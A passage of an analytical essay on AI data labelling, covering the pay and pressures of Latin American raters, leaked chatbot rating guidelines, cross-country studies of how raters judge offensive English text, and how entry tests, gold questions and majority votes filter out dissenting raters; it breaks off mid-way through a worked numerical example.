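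Few of the workers could afford to lose this work. Venezuelan prices rose by an average of about 3,000 percent in 2020, and by March 2021 the minimum wage was worth about $1 a month, according to the workers. On the platforms they earned between $15 and $60 a week, averaging around $20, so a typical week paid about as much as 20 months on the minimum wage. Rodrigo had quit his job as an IT consultant because online platforms were the only way he could earn dollars. Olivia had diabetes and paid for her own insulin. She was afraid to go out during the pandemic, so Tasksource was her only source of income. Carolina looked for the best-paid tasks, but said the platform offered so few in Venezuela that she had to take what she could get. People in this position can't easily refuse a task they find objectionable, let alone argue about a definition.

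Fear was less of a reason for workers to follow instructions at Alamo. The company paid a regular wage of $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum in Argentina in 2019, and recruited young people from slums in and around Buenos Aires. One of its project managers said it preferred not to hire applicants who might find work elsewhere. The workers were satisfied with their jobs, which were better than the informal work they had done before. One, Nati, said she now had "a desk, a future". Most said they would follow the requester's view if an instruction was unclear, because the requester knew what the system was for and how it would make money.

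That is a sensible reason to comply, and it would apply equally to a well-paid rater in Boston. Miceli and Posada mostly emphasize poverty and dependence, which surely made disobeying riskier. But they had no comparison group of financially secure workers, so they can't show how much of the obedience came from need and how much from ordinary deference to a client.

Training encouraged workers to apply the rules in the same way. Alamo's teams held meetings for what a quality analyst called "criteria alignment", where they checked "that we all think in the same way". Tasksource put recruits through unpaid, week-long online boot camps with Latin American coaches. One worker, Cecilia, remembered being told that "you have to think like a machine and not like a human". The coaches said that if she labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might crash into a police car, and it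 would be her fault.

Workers who thought a rule was wrong had few ways to say so. On all three platforms they had to choose from fixed labels and couldn't suggest new ones, although Clickrating let them comment on the results they were assessing. Juan said that asking any question in Workerhub's official chat channel could get a worker banned. At Alamo, complaints passed through team leaders and managers and rarely reached the client. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters, by contrast, had a shared chat room.

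Silencing workers also caused problems for requesters. One requester wrote a rule for pedestrians sitting on the ground and later had to issue an update about people lying down. Workers could have pointed out that some people sleep on the street.

Workers turned to one another for help, partly because most of those in the study knew little English. Tasksource and Clickrating gave instructions only in English, and Workerhub added automatic translations that contained mistakes. Workers therefore wrote their own guides in Spanish, with translations of the categories and examples, and advice on when to apply them. One worker who wrote a guide to a hate speech task called "No Hatred" promised readers the most important tips for avoiding a ban. Many groups also shared advice on giving the same answers as the majority.

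These guides and the groups' warnings about faulty tasks helped people keep their income. But the guides also spread the requester's interpretation, or at least one worker's best guess at it. If a popular guide was wrong about what the requester meant, hundreds of people could have made the same mistake, and their agreement would have looked like evidence that they were right.

Miceli and Posada didn't measure how many labels workers would have changed if they had felt free to disagree. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, provides some broader support. It concludes that workers in insecure jobs put the requester's wishes ahead of their honest opinion to avoid losing money. But this isn't independent confirmation, because Posada co-wrote the review and it covers the conference series that published the Latin American study.

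The requester's control was also incomplete. Alamo's workers had organised to demand fixed salaries and benefits, and the company had made them permanent staff. Its largest client wrote instructions jointly with Alamo's managers and team leaders. An outsourcing company with offices and a long-standing client could allow negotiation that the platforms didn't.

### Chatbot guidelines that became public in 2025

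The first large set of chatbot guidelines became public because Scale AI ran projects for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes 85 documents totalling thousands of pages. At least seven were manuals for improving Google's chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini), for example at answering complex questions. Some still carried Google's branding, although Scale AI was supposed to be hiding its clients' identities.

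Surge AI, a rival vendor that works for Google and OpenAI, also left an 83-page safety document public. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes it in the most detail. Surge wrote the document to help contract workers recruited through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech decide which requests a chatbot should refuse. Most of the latest changes allowed chatbots to do more than before. Surge told raters that if they were marking answers as unsafe when they personally thought them fine, "you may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". This gives the rater's own judgement some weight, but only when it favours leniency.

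Some of Surge's rules would make sense almost anywhere. Raters in Nairobi and Chicago, for example, have little reason to disagree about burglary. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?", but it may explain in general terms how people break into them. It may also describe how manufacturers make guns and compare different kinds, but it mustn't give instructions for making a 3D-printed gun. A rater from a country where few people own guns might want a different rule there.

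Raters have to decide which country's laws apply when they follow the seemingly universal rule against encouraging harmful illegal behaviour. Futurism points out that "illegal" is a vague standard because laws differ around the world. Kenyan law, for example, punishes sex between men, while American law doesn't. A rater in Nairobi who applied Kenyan law and thought relationships between men harmful could reject dating advice that an American client considered harmless.

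Surge also banned all medical advice. The chatbot was to give a "punt disclaimer", saying that it couldn't help and that the user should consult a healthcare professional. This disclaimer is much less useful to people who can't easily see a doctor, although nothing in its wording is specific to one culture.

Applying the rules about gay people depends more on the rater's background. A chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing an agenda on everyone else, but it should agree to tell a good joke about gay people if the joke isn't insulting. Surge suggested a joke about straight and gay French fries. To judge it, a rater has to know both meanings of "straight", and it helps if she calls the food fries rather than chips, as people in Nairobi do. The rule also requires her to treat sexual orientation as a "protected characteristic", whatever she believes. Many Americans would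 disagree with parts of this too, so the rule represents one side of an American argument more than a national consensus.

Under another rule, raters had to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that this showed "techno-solutionist" thinking, the belief that technology can solve most social problems. He considered the guidelines typical of data labelling around the world. He also thought they disproved the idea that the work is unskilled, since raters have to decide whether a question comes from curiosity or bad intentions.

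Surge took the document offline after Inc. got in touch. It said the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", with deliberately provocative examples to teach its models what is dangerous. The document was last updated in July 2024, only a year before the article appeared, which is hard to reconcile with Surge's claim about its age, although much of the text could be older. Surge may have used it only for research, so we can't assume that any company's chatbot follows these rules. It is also unclear whether people in the Global South ever used them. The workers Futurism mentions in the Philippines, Pakistan, Kenya and India are examples from the industry in general, and Inc. doesn't say where Surge's raters live.

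Other documents concerned tone, and raters from different places are more likely to disagree about tone than about burglary. Business Insider (2025) reported in July that Google and Meta were using freelancers from Outlier and a similar service, Alignerr, to make their chatbots less "preachy". The freelancers had to flag answers that seemed to lecture or nudge the user, including on sensitive subjects, and sometimes rewrite them. For a Google project on Outlier, codenamed Mint, they received lists of sample responses to avoid. The companies hoped that friendlier chatbots would keep people engaged.

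Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a marriage proposal, and it reminds him to speak to both families first. One rater may consider this a lecture, while another may think it rude to leave out. A rule against preachiness favours the first rater's reaction, and it affects the tone of almost every conversation. Freelancers who rewrite answers may still add some of their own phrasing, but only within the tone the client wants.

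American companies don't all want the same thing either. Another Business Insider report, on how xAI trains its chatbot Grok, describes a document listing topics that Grok should avoid unless a user raises them. These included what xAI called "social phobias", such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, as well as political and climate "activism". The company expected its raters, whom it calls tutors, to spot bias in answers on these subjects. Four workers said the training seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs, and one described the result as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". xAI didn't respond to the claims.

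Raters would struggle to apply these instructions without knowing American politics well. But a rater who moved from Surge's rules to xAI's might have to change her approach to prejudice considerably, even though both clients would be American. Raters learn to apply a particular company's norms, and calling these "American values" hides how much the companies differ.

Some chatbot guidelines make few cultural demands. Wang and colleagues published the guidelines for HelpSteer3, in which raters ranked two answers by strength of preference and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. A few of the examples are American, such as Social Security numbers as personal data and the Golden Gate Bridge as the subject of an image request. Raters working in other languages could flag a task if it involved a lot of text in a language other than their own or English, which implies that everyone was expected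 to cope with English. The guidelines contain little about race, manners or good taste, so a rater has more freedom to use her own judgement, unless she has learned on other platforms to guess what the client wants.

### The case for the requester's rule

Requesters have good reasons for wanting everyone to follow the same rule. Eva, who manages a labelling company in Bulgaria, told Miceli and Posada that mistakes come less from laziness than from people interpreting the same thing differently. A self-driving car can't learn to recognise police cars if every worker has a different idea of what to label as one. If half the raters reward a chatbot for explaining burglary in general terms and the other half punish it, their ratings don't teach it clearly whether to do so. Röttger and colleagues found in their hate speech experiment that a detailed guideline can greatly increase agreement. But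 the shared rule needn't be American, since one written in Nairobi could be just as consistent.

A product for American users may need American rules. A Venezuelan postal van would be a poor example of a mail truck for a self-driving car that will operate only in Ohio. A company whose customers are mostly American can reasonably ask raters to consider what those customers would find rude, just as a call centre in Manila teaches its staff what callers expect. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that a company offers worldwide. It also doesn't justify the requester's answer in Gonzalo's case, because millions of Latinos live in the United States, and many of them would probably read "kick the latinos out" much as he did.

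A requester can also write a common rule that gives different answers in different places. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) do this for people who rate search results, which isn't chatbot work but involves similar judgements. Each task has a "locale", a combination of language and region, such as English (US). Google tells raters to "represent the cultural standards of your rating locale", and not to rely on their own opinions, religious beliefs or political views. Raters who don't know the language and place well enough should tell their employer. The heading, which now refers to "People in their Rating Locale", used to read "Raters Must Represent the User", according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds*.

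Google's guidelines avoid several of the problems that Miceli and Posada found. Google defines the dominant meaning of a query as what most users mean by it, and reminds raters that people in different locales may expect different things. It also asks them to give high ratings to very helpful results for less common but reasonable meanings. Its list of groups that may face hatred includes castes, with Dalits as the example. The list ends with any other trait linked to systemic discrimination, such as homelessness, so it can cover some of the prejudice against poor people that Workerhub's definition missed.

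The guidelines still have an American core. Veteran status is on the list of groups, as it is in American employment law. Raters everywhere must follow US federal law on sexual images of children, though few people would object to a strict rule on that subject. English also keeps its special position, because raters may never mark an English page as foreign, even in a country where few people can read it. In a Catalan task, for example, they mustn't flag pages in Catalan, English or Spanish, which most Catalan speakers in Spain also know.

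Google's rule limits raters' choices but draws on local knowledge that the requester may lack. A Kenyan who rates results for Kenya can use a lifetime of experience of what Kenyans find useful, offensive or polite. If the locale is English (US), she has to imagine what Americans would think. Under a rule like this, the Kenyans who work through borrowed Canadian accounts would have to judge as Canadians.

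## How far raters from different countries disagree about the same English text

A requester's rule changes a rating only if the rater would otherwise have answered differently. We can't tell how often that happens from Gonzalo's disagreement with a requester over one post. Researchers have tried to find out by giving the same English text to people in different countries. They have found national differences, but these are generally much smaller than the differences between individuals from the same country.

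### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, ran the largest of these experiments. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 35 English social media comments, plus five harmless ones as an attention check, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" (0) to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments in the full collection. India supplied 444 participants, Nigeria 366 and Ghana 164. The study didn't cover Kenya, the Philippines or Venezuela.

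Participants in the Arab countries gave the highest average score, 1.19, followed by Latin Americans with 1.13. Those in Oceania and in East Asia (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) gave the lowest, 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. Participants in the Arab countries, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region were more inclined to call a comment offensive than those in North America, Western Europe, Oceania and East Asia.

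These gaps were small, though with thousands of participants even a small gap can be statistically significant. The widest, 0.39 points, is less than a third of the typical spread of scores within a region. Davani and colleagues attributed 39.5 percent of the variation in scores to differences between individuals, 2.9 percent to differences between countries and 0.7 percent to differences between regions. The rest presumably comes from the comments themselves and from inconsistent answers.

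These percentages describe how severe people are in general, not which comments they object to. If Indians and Americans had the same average score but took offence at entirely different comments, the share for countries could still be close to zero. The 39.5 percent also includes people who score everything high or everything low. That habit would affect the labels for a toxicity filter but not a preference comparison, which depends only on which of two answers a rater prefers.

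In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) come closer to measuring disagreement about particular comments. They classified each score in the same data as offensive or not offensive, then calculated how well people agreed with others from their own region and with everyone else. Their measure compares the observed disagreement with the amount that random answers would produce, giving 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

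| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Arab countries | 0.133 | 0.113 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 |
| India and Singapore | 0.103 | 0.099 |
| East Asia | 0.087 | 0.087 |

Participants from Sub-Saharan Africa stood out most from the rest, agreeing with one another 1.36 times as much as with outsiders. Participants from the Indian region agreed with one another about as much as with outsiders, and Indian and Singaporean women agreed more with outsiders than with each other. Agreement was low throughout, partly because the researchers had chosen half the comments for being likely to divide people. Even allowing for that, where two people live is a poor predictor of whether they will agree.

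The regions are also crude groupings. North America consists of 378 Canadians and only 173 Americans, which matters when comparing raters elsewhere with an American requester. India is grouped with Singapore. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that India contains many cultures, and that the people who answer online surveys in each country may come mostly from some of its cultures.

### Whether moral values explain the differences

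Davani and colleagues suspected that moral values explained the regional differences. After rating the comments, participants completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same data, gives the example that everyone should try to comfort people going through something hard. Participants' answers produce a score from 1 to 5 for each of six values: care for others, equality, proportionality (people getting what they have earned), authority, loyalty and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination).

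The researchers confirmed that raters from different regions differed in how offensive they found the comments and on each value. They then added the values to their statistical model one at a time to see whether any accounted for part of the regional difference in offence. Only care and purity did. Someone who scored one point higher on care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for purity was 0.05.

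Davani and colleagues found no significant effect of a country's average care or purity score, and conclude that individual values matter more than national ones. But their estimates for the country averages, 0.27 for care and 0.05 for purity, were at least as large as those for individuals, and with only 21 countries it is hard to tell such effects from chance. They also say that moral values play "a crucial role", which seems too strong for an effect of 0.14 points when individual scores typically vary by more than a point.

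### Hate speech in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts labelled by 1,061 raters in the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The raters were shown the United Nations' definition of hate speech and some examples, and asked whether each post was hateful, yes or no, which is the kind of answer that labelling for a filter usually requires. Five people from each country judged every post, and the majority answer became that country's label.

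All five countries gave the same label to 56.2 percent of the posts. One country disagreed with the other four on another 25.5 percent, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18 percent.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with nationality. Two countries agreed on 78.8 percent of posts on average. Lee and colleagues then ignored where the raters lived, repeatedly drew two random groups of five ratings for each post, and compared the groups' majority answers. These random groups agreed on about 81 percent of posts, so grouping people by country lowered agreement by only about two percentage points on average.

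Agreement varied widely between pairs of countries. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7 percent of posts, more than the random groups did, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74 percent. Agreement tended to be lower between countries further apart on a standard index of cultural distance. Singapore differed most from the others, but it was also the only country where the researchers recruited through a platform called Tictag, so some of its apparent difference may be due to the platform.

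Countries disagreed more about posts from outside the United States. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5 percent of the 980 posts from an older collection that mainly reflects North America. They agreed on 76.2 percent of the other 600, which Lee and colleagues collected from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa using local words for groups that people often insult.

Australian, British and South African raters labelled a post containing a slur for Aboriginal Australians as hateful, but American raters didn't. Only the South African raters didn't label a racist joke about trees in Harlem as hateful. American raters can therefore miss an insult that raters elsewhere would catch, and vice versa.

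Local raters aren't necessarily the best judges. Australian and British raters considered a post complaining that Malays act "holier than thou" hateful, but Singaporean raters did not. Malays are a minority in Singapore, so the label most Singaporean raters chose may not reflect what Malays there think. Lee and colleagues didn't compare ethnic groups within Singapore, but they suggest doing so.

### Conversations with chatbots

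Social media posts are only a stand-in for chatbot answers, so Google researchers built the DICES dataset from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that raters in India and the United States judged one set of 990 conversations, and Americans alone judged a second set of 350.

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), an earlier paper by Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, compares the Indian and American raters. For the chatbot's last reply in each conversation, the raters answered 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and political references, choosing safe, unsafe or unsure for each question. About 40 people rated each conversation, and the votes for safe and unsafe were nearly equal in roughly a quarter of them.

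Two Americans typically gave different answers to about one of the 24 questions, and two Indians to more than two. So the Indians had a less unified view than the Americans, but not necessarily an opposing one. Recruitment seems to have mattered too. Indians from the first of the two rater pools agreed with each other about as well as Americans from the second. The most divided group was Indian men from the second pool. That pool had only 12 Indians, so a few unusual people could account for much of the national difference.

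The researchers repeated the exercise four months later, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Some of the apparent disagreement between raters must therefore come from individuals answering inconsistently.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combines all the DICES data, covering 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Its model includes ethnicity, gender, age and education, but not country. Ethnicity alone made little clear difference, but it mattered more in combination with gender. South Asian women were substantially less likely than white raters of either sex to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to call one unsafe. The round of data collection made the largest difference, but that result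 is hard to interpret because the rounds used mostly different people, and the last used different conversations and only Americans.

Homan and colleagues also give an example of wide disagreement within one country. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Seventy percent of black American raters considered this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of white American raters. An American guideline on such a conversation would have to side with one of these groups.

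Unlike these studies, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records which chatbot answers people preferred. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 English conversations with 21 chatbot models. At the start of each conversation, participants saw up to four answers from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants had no guideline and chose their own questions, though the researchers asked for some on controversial subjects or personal values.

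Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models changed from one group to another. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, a version of Llama fell seven places in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

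The regional changes in the rankings are hard to trust, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a great deal. The British and American samples made up at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, so each of the other regions probably had fewer than 200. Participants also asked different questions, so a model could rise in one region just because it was good at what people there wanted to discuss. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people in any other region.

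In PRISM, Americans who saw the most popular model's answer beside three others rated it highest only 45 percent of the time, which shows how much people in one country can differ. Even when people asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, they preferred different kinds of answer. However, rankings don't give shares of variation comparable to the 39.5 and 2.9 percent for offensive comments.

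Some of this variation is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave two identical answers from the same model scores that were 15 to 90 points apart. The search excluded smaller gaps, so it doesn't show how often people are this inconsistent.

A newer dataset, Community Alignment, more closely resembles a rater's ordinary work. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) uses its English part, in which 1,220 people in India and the United States held about 26,500 conversations and chose the best of four answers after each turn. The conversations are split almost equally between the two countries, so they would suit a comparison of Indian and American preferences. *Topics as Proxies* instead uses them to test how a user's earlier conversation affects the advice a chatbot gives.

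### Kenya, Nigeria and the people these studies reach

Two studies from 2026 include Kenya and Nigeria, but they measure agreement within each country. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators labelled 45,000 tweets per country as hateful, offensive or neutral. Agreement was 0.63 in India, 0.53 in Nigeria and 0.51 in Kenya, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For *GENDIS* (2026), small panels labelled 3,200 YouTube comments per country for what they said about gender. Agreement was around 0.8 in India, between 0.7 and 0.8 in Kenya, and about 0.5 in Nigeria.

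Kenya's figures resemble Nigeria's in one study and are closer to India's in the other, which suggests that the figures depend heavily on the task and the panel. The annotators in *GENDIS* also judged different comments in each country, so its results can't show whether a Kenyan and a Nigerian would disagree about the same comment.

Indian raters agreed with each other more in *GENDIS* than in the 21-country experiment and DICES, where their agreement was unusually low. One possible explanation is that Indians agree more about Indian comments than about foreign ones, in which case some of the disagreement in the earlier studies came from unfamiliar material. But the panels in *GENDIS* were small and may have worked more closely together, which could also explain the difference.

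*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a larger gap in who labelled tweets as sexist. For annotators from Africa, the odds of applying the label were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If the comparison group had an even chance of labelling a tweet sexist, an African annotator would do so only about 6 percent of the time.

But the same analysis attributes 92 percent of the variation in labels to the tweets and 8 percent to everything else, including the annotators' backgrounds. Most tweets were presumably so clearly sexist or so clearly harmless that even a large shift in the odds would rarely change the label. The direction of the shift also differs from the 21-country experiment, where participants from Nigeria and Ghana were more willing than North Americans to call comments offensive. Africans may be stricter about insults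 in general but slower to classify something as sexism, or the two studies may have reached different kinds of people.

None of these comparisons gives a separate result for Filipinos, although the Philippines supplied more of HelpSteer3's general English raters than any other country in the Global South.

People who answer English-language surveys online aren't typical of their countries. The 21-country experiment accepted only people who said they read and wrote English very well. Three quarters of its Ghanaian participants were 30 or younger, and two thirds were men. Kirk and colleagues say that PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. National differences might well be larger among people who speak little English and rarely go online.

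This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what Ghanaians in general find offensive. It matters less for chatbot ratings, because chatbot raters also tend to be fluent in English and comfortable online, and are often young. A bigger difference is that most participants in the 21-country experiment weren't professional raters. Davani and colleagues avoided dedicated labelling platforms partly because experience and training there can affect how people answer. Professional raters may already have learned to judge as their clients do, so they might disagree less across borders.

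### Which subjects divide countries

How much raters from different countries disagree depends a good deal on the subject. In *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues compared the majority verdicts of the eight regions on different kinds of comment. Comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation scored 0.47 on their measure of disagreement, those they chose as ambiguous scored 0.41, and those that expressed a moral sentiment scored 0.31.

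One of the most divisive comments asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law". Participants in the Arab countries, the Indian region, Latin America and North America found it offensive, while those in sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe, East Asia and Oceania didn't. Another blamed feminism for transgender athletes. Participants in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found that comment offensive, while those in the other four regions didn't.

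On both comments, North Americans sided with Arabs and Latin Americans, and sub-Saharan Africans sided with Western Europeans, so neither comment divided the West from the Global South. But these examples are weaker evidence than they look, because each region's verdict could depend on as few as three people, and one of them changing her mind could reverse it.

Raters from different countries also disagree about ethnicity, especially when an insult depends on local knowledge, as CREHate's examples show. Caste is largely unmeasured. Davani and colleagues didn't record participants' caste, and they note that English-language data probably contain few insults specific to particular regions. An interviewee in *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of content moderation in the Global South, said caste, religion and gender are intertwined in Indian hate speech. The interviewee's team had brought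 in feminist activists, gender specialists and survivors of harassment to label coded posts that were both misogynist and Islamophobic. An experiment that gives Indians and Americans the same American comments will miss most disagreements of this kind.

The effect of politics is harder to isolate. Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the posts on which countries disagreed and assigned a likely reason to each. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by raters' opinions on divisive subjects. These opinions mattered more for posts from outside the American collection, many of which were comments on news videos. But Americans also disagree with each other about politics, so a rater's party may matter more than their nationality.

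Judgements of politeness probably matter more for everyday chatbot use, but these studies provide little evidence about them. Swearing was the third most common reason for disagreement in CREHate, because people differ on how rude a word is. *Think Outside the Data* quotes someone who said that "dawg" is friendly in America but disrespectful in Kenya, which is a useful example but only one person's opinion. None of these experiments asked people in different countries which of two helpful answers was more courteous, the kind of choice chatbot raters make all the time.

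Raters can also misunderstand idioms without reporting it. The 21-country experiment let participants report that they didn't understand a comment. North Americans, Western Europeans and people in Oceania did so about 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for sub-Saharan Africans and East Asians. The lower figure may reflect less willingness to admit confusion, since it seems unlikely that Nigerians and Vietnamese people understood English social media better than Canadians did. If so, some of the ratings from these regions were guesses. None of the experiments tested spelling or the choice between two equally correct phrases, so they can't show whether raters prefer the English of their own country.

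There is much less reason to expect national differences over factual accuracy. PRISM's participants broadly agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their values, which averaged 54. But people who agree that accuracy matters can still disagree about whether an answer is accurate. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers checked claims in 50 PRISM conversations, allowing up to 30 minutes for each one. A rater paid by the task can't afford to take that long, so disagreements about facts may have more to do with time and expertise than with nationality.

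### What a guideline changes

Most of these experiments asked for people's own views, so they show what a guideline might override but not what happens when raters have to follow one. A few offer some evidence on this, including the 21-country experiment. It gave half the participants a one-sentence definition of "extremely offensive" language, which mentioned profanity and hurtful words meant to insult a person or group, while the other half used their own idea of offensiveness. A statistic that compares the differences between regions with the variation inside them was about a fifth lower with the definition (15.2 against 19.0), but the regional differences were still clear in both halves.

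CREHate's raters had a definition and examples, but their ratings still differed by country. This fits what Röttger and colleagues found about short definitions. A definition of a sentence or two leaves raters to decide for themselves what counts as an insult.

A detailed guideline can probably reduce this disagreement considerably. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) describes three teams, working in English, Urdu and Spanish, who labelled tweets as hateful or not. They received training, discussed cultural differences and followed a common guideline, which said, for example, that expressions of frustration weren't hateful. Agreement within each team was between 0.80 and 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All three teams then labelled the same 510 tweets in English translation, and agreement across the teams was 0.79, almost as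 high as within them.

These teams represent languages rather than countries. There was no comparison group without the guideline, and the tweets may have been easier to judge than the ones in the other experiments, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the rule, the training or the discussions. We also can't tell from the figure whether the raters agreed with the guideline or, like Gonzalo, merely had to follow it.

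## How quality checks and averaging remove dissenting answers

Requesters use guidelines to make raters agree, and they also drop raters and answers that don't match. Before an answer reaches the training data, the rater may have to pass an entry test and gold questions (test items with answers fixed in advance, mixed into the ordinary work), and the answer may be compared with those of colleagues or the requester's staff, checked by a reviewer and put to a vote. Most of these checks detect mismatches, so, like the accuracy scores on Tasksource and Workerhub, they can penalise a careful rater who disagrees as well as one who wasn't reading.

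### What each check removes

Entry tests remove people before they start work. Meta describes four in *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the chatbot model of that name. One covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Another included questions on sensitive topics, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the answers. A third had 31 questions about the quality of chatbot answers, and candidates passed if they shared the preferences of Meta's own team on more than 26. A candidate who missed five would have failed, whether she was tired or found the team's preferred answers impolite. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, notes that these tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers, and that Meta's later papers don't explain how it selects raters.

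Easy questions separate the two kinds of miss better. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, required candidate raters to judge at least nine out of ten pairs of easily distinguished answers correctly. Fifty people took the test and the researchers recruited 16. But they had invited only native English speakers from the United States, Britain and Canada, which excluded raters in Nairobi before the test began. *D2VBench* (2026), a collection of everyday value dilemmas, used a much less neutral test. Candidates labelled 50 items and had to score above 0.75 for agreement with the official answers, where 1 is perfect. Because the items are about values, that requirement can easily exclude people for holding different ones.

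Requesters keep testing raters during the work with gold questions, which have official answers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) distinguishes these from attention checks such as "What is the third word on this page?" A rater who gets that wrong wasn't paying attention, wherever she comes from. But raters can easily spot such a question, pass it and still do the real work badly. Gold questions can resemble ordinary tasks, which makes them harder to spot, but missing one then shows only that the rater and the requester disagree. The rater has probably been careless if the question is about arithmetic, but if it is about whether a reply is condescending, there is no way to tell whether she was careless or judged it differently. Experts have to write the official answers, which is expensive, so requesters may have only a few gold questions and get a rough estimate of each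 rater's reliability.

Jigsaw, a Google unit, used ten gold questions to filter the people who labelled its comments for toxicity. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) found three groups among those who still disagreed with the majority: spammers, people who made occasional mistakes and people who understood the comments differently. Of these three groups, the paper recommends keeping only the last, but a score out of ten can't distinguish it from the other two.

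Requesters also check how often raters agree with colleagues or staff. OpenAI checked both in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a forerunner of InstructGPT. New raters went through paid training, where they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who stayed got 10 to 20 percent of their questions from a shared pool, so OpenAI could compare them, and it dismissed the worst performers. Checks like these remove people who often disagree, whatever their reason, and the others learn what the researchers like. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes a gentler method called CrowdTruth, which identifies raters who constantly disagree with everyone else and is designed not to penalise an occasional departure from the majority.

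Reviewers can recognise a careful answer they disagree with, but whether they keep it depends on their instructions. Meta's reviewers approved only example answers that matched the guideline, and could edit the style of the others or reject them. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, required raters to explain each choice in writing. A model flagged vague explanations, and people then reviewed the raters with many flags. A rater with an unusual opinion and a good reason can pass this check, but a careful rater who struggles to write English might not.

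A majority vote discards minority answers but keeps the raters who gave them. Large labelling projects typically collect about three ratings per item, according to Eckman and colleagues. If two raters choose A and one chooses B, the dataset records A, whether the third rater was careless or had thought harder than the others. Majority voting favours whichever view is most common among the raters who have passed the earlier checks, whether or not that view is American.

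### A worked example

These checks can reinforce each other. In an example with invented numbers, a requester has 100 raters, of whom 60 follow a local norm and 40 follow the guideline's norm. They take a test of ten gold questions, four of which depend on culture, and pass if they miss no more than two. The guideline raters miss each question 5 percent of the time. The local-norm raters are just as careful and miss the six neutral questions at the same rate, but they miss the four cultural ones 60 percent of the time.

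A guideline rater has a 59.9 percent chance of missing no questions (0.95 to the tenth power), a 31.5 percent chance of missing one and a 7.5 percent chance of missing two. The total chance of passing is therefore about 99 percent.

A local-norm rater can pass in three ways, depending on how many cultural questions she misses:

| Cultural questions missed | Chance of this | Neutral questions she may still miss | Chance of staying within that | Chance of both |
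|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 2 | 99.8% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 1 | 96.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0 | 73.5% | 25.4% |

The last column adds up to about 43 percent. On average, 39.5 of the 40 guideline raters and only 25.7 of the 60 local-norm raters pass. The local-norm share of raters therefore falls from 60 percent to about 39 percent (25.7 / 65.2).

The raters now compare two chatbot answers, A and B. Suppose 30 percent of the local-norm raters and 80 percent of the guideline raters prefer A. Support for A before and after the test is:

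Before: 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.50

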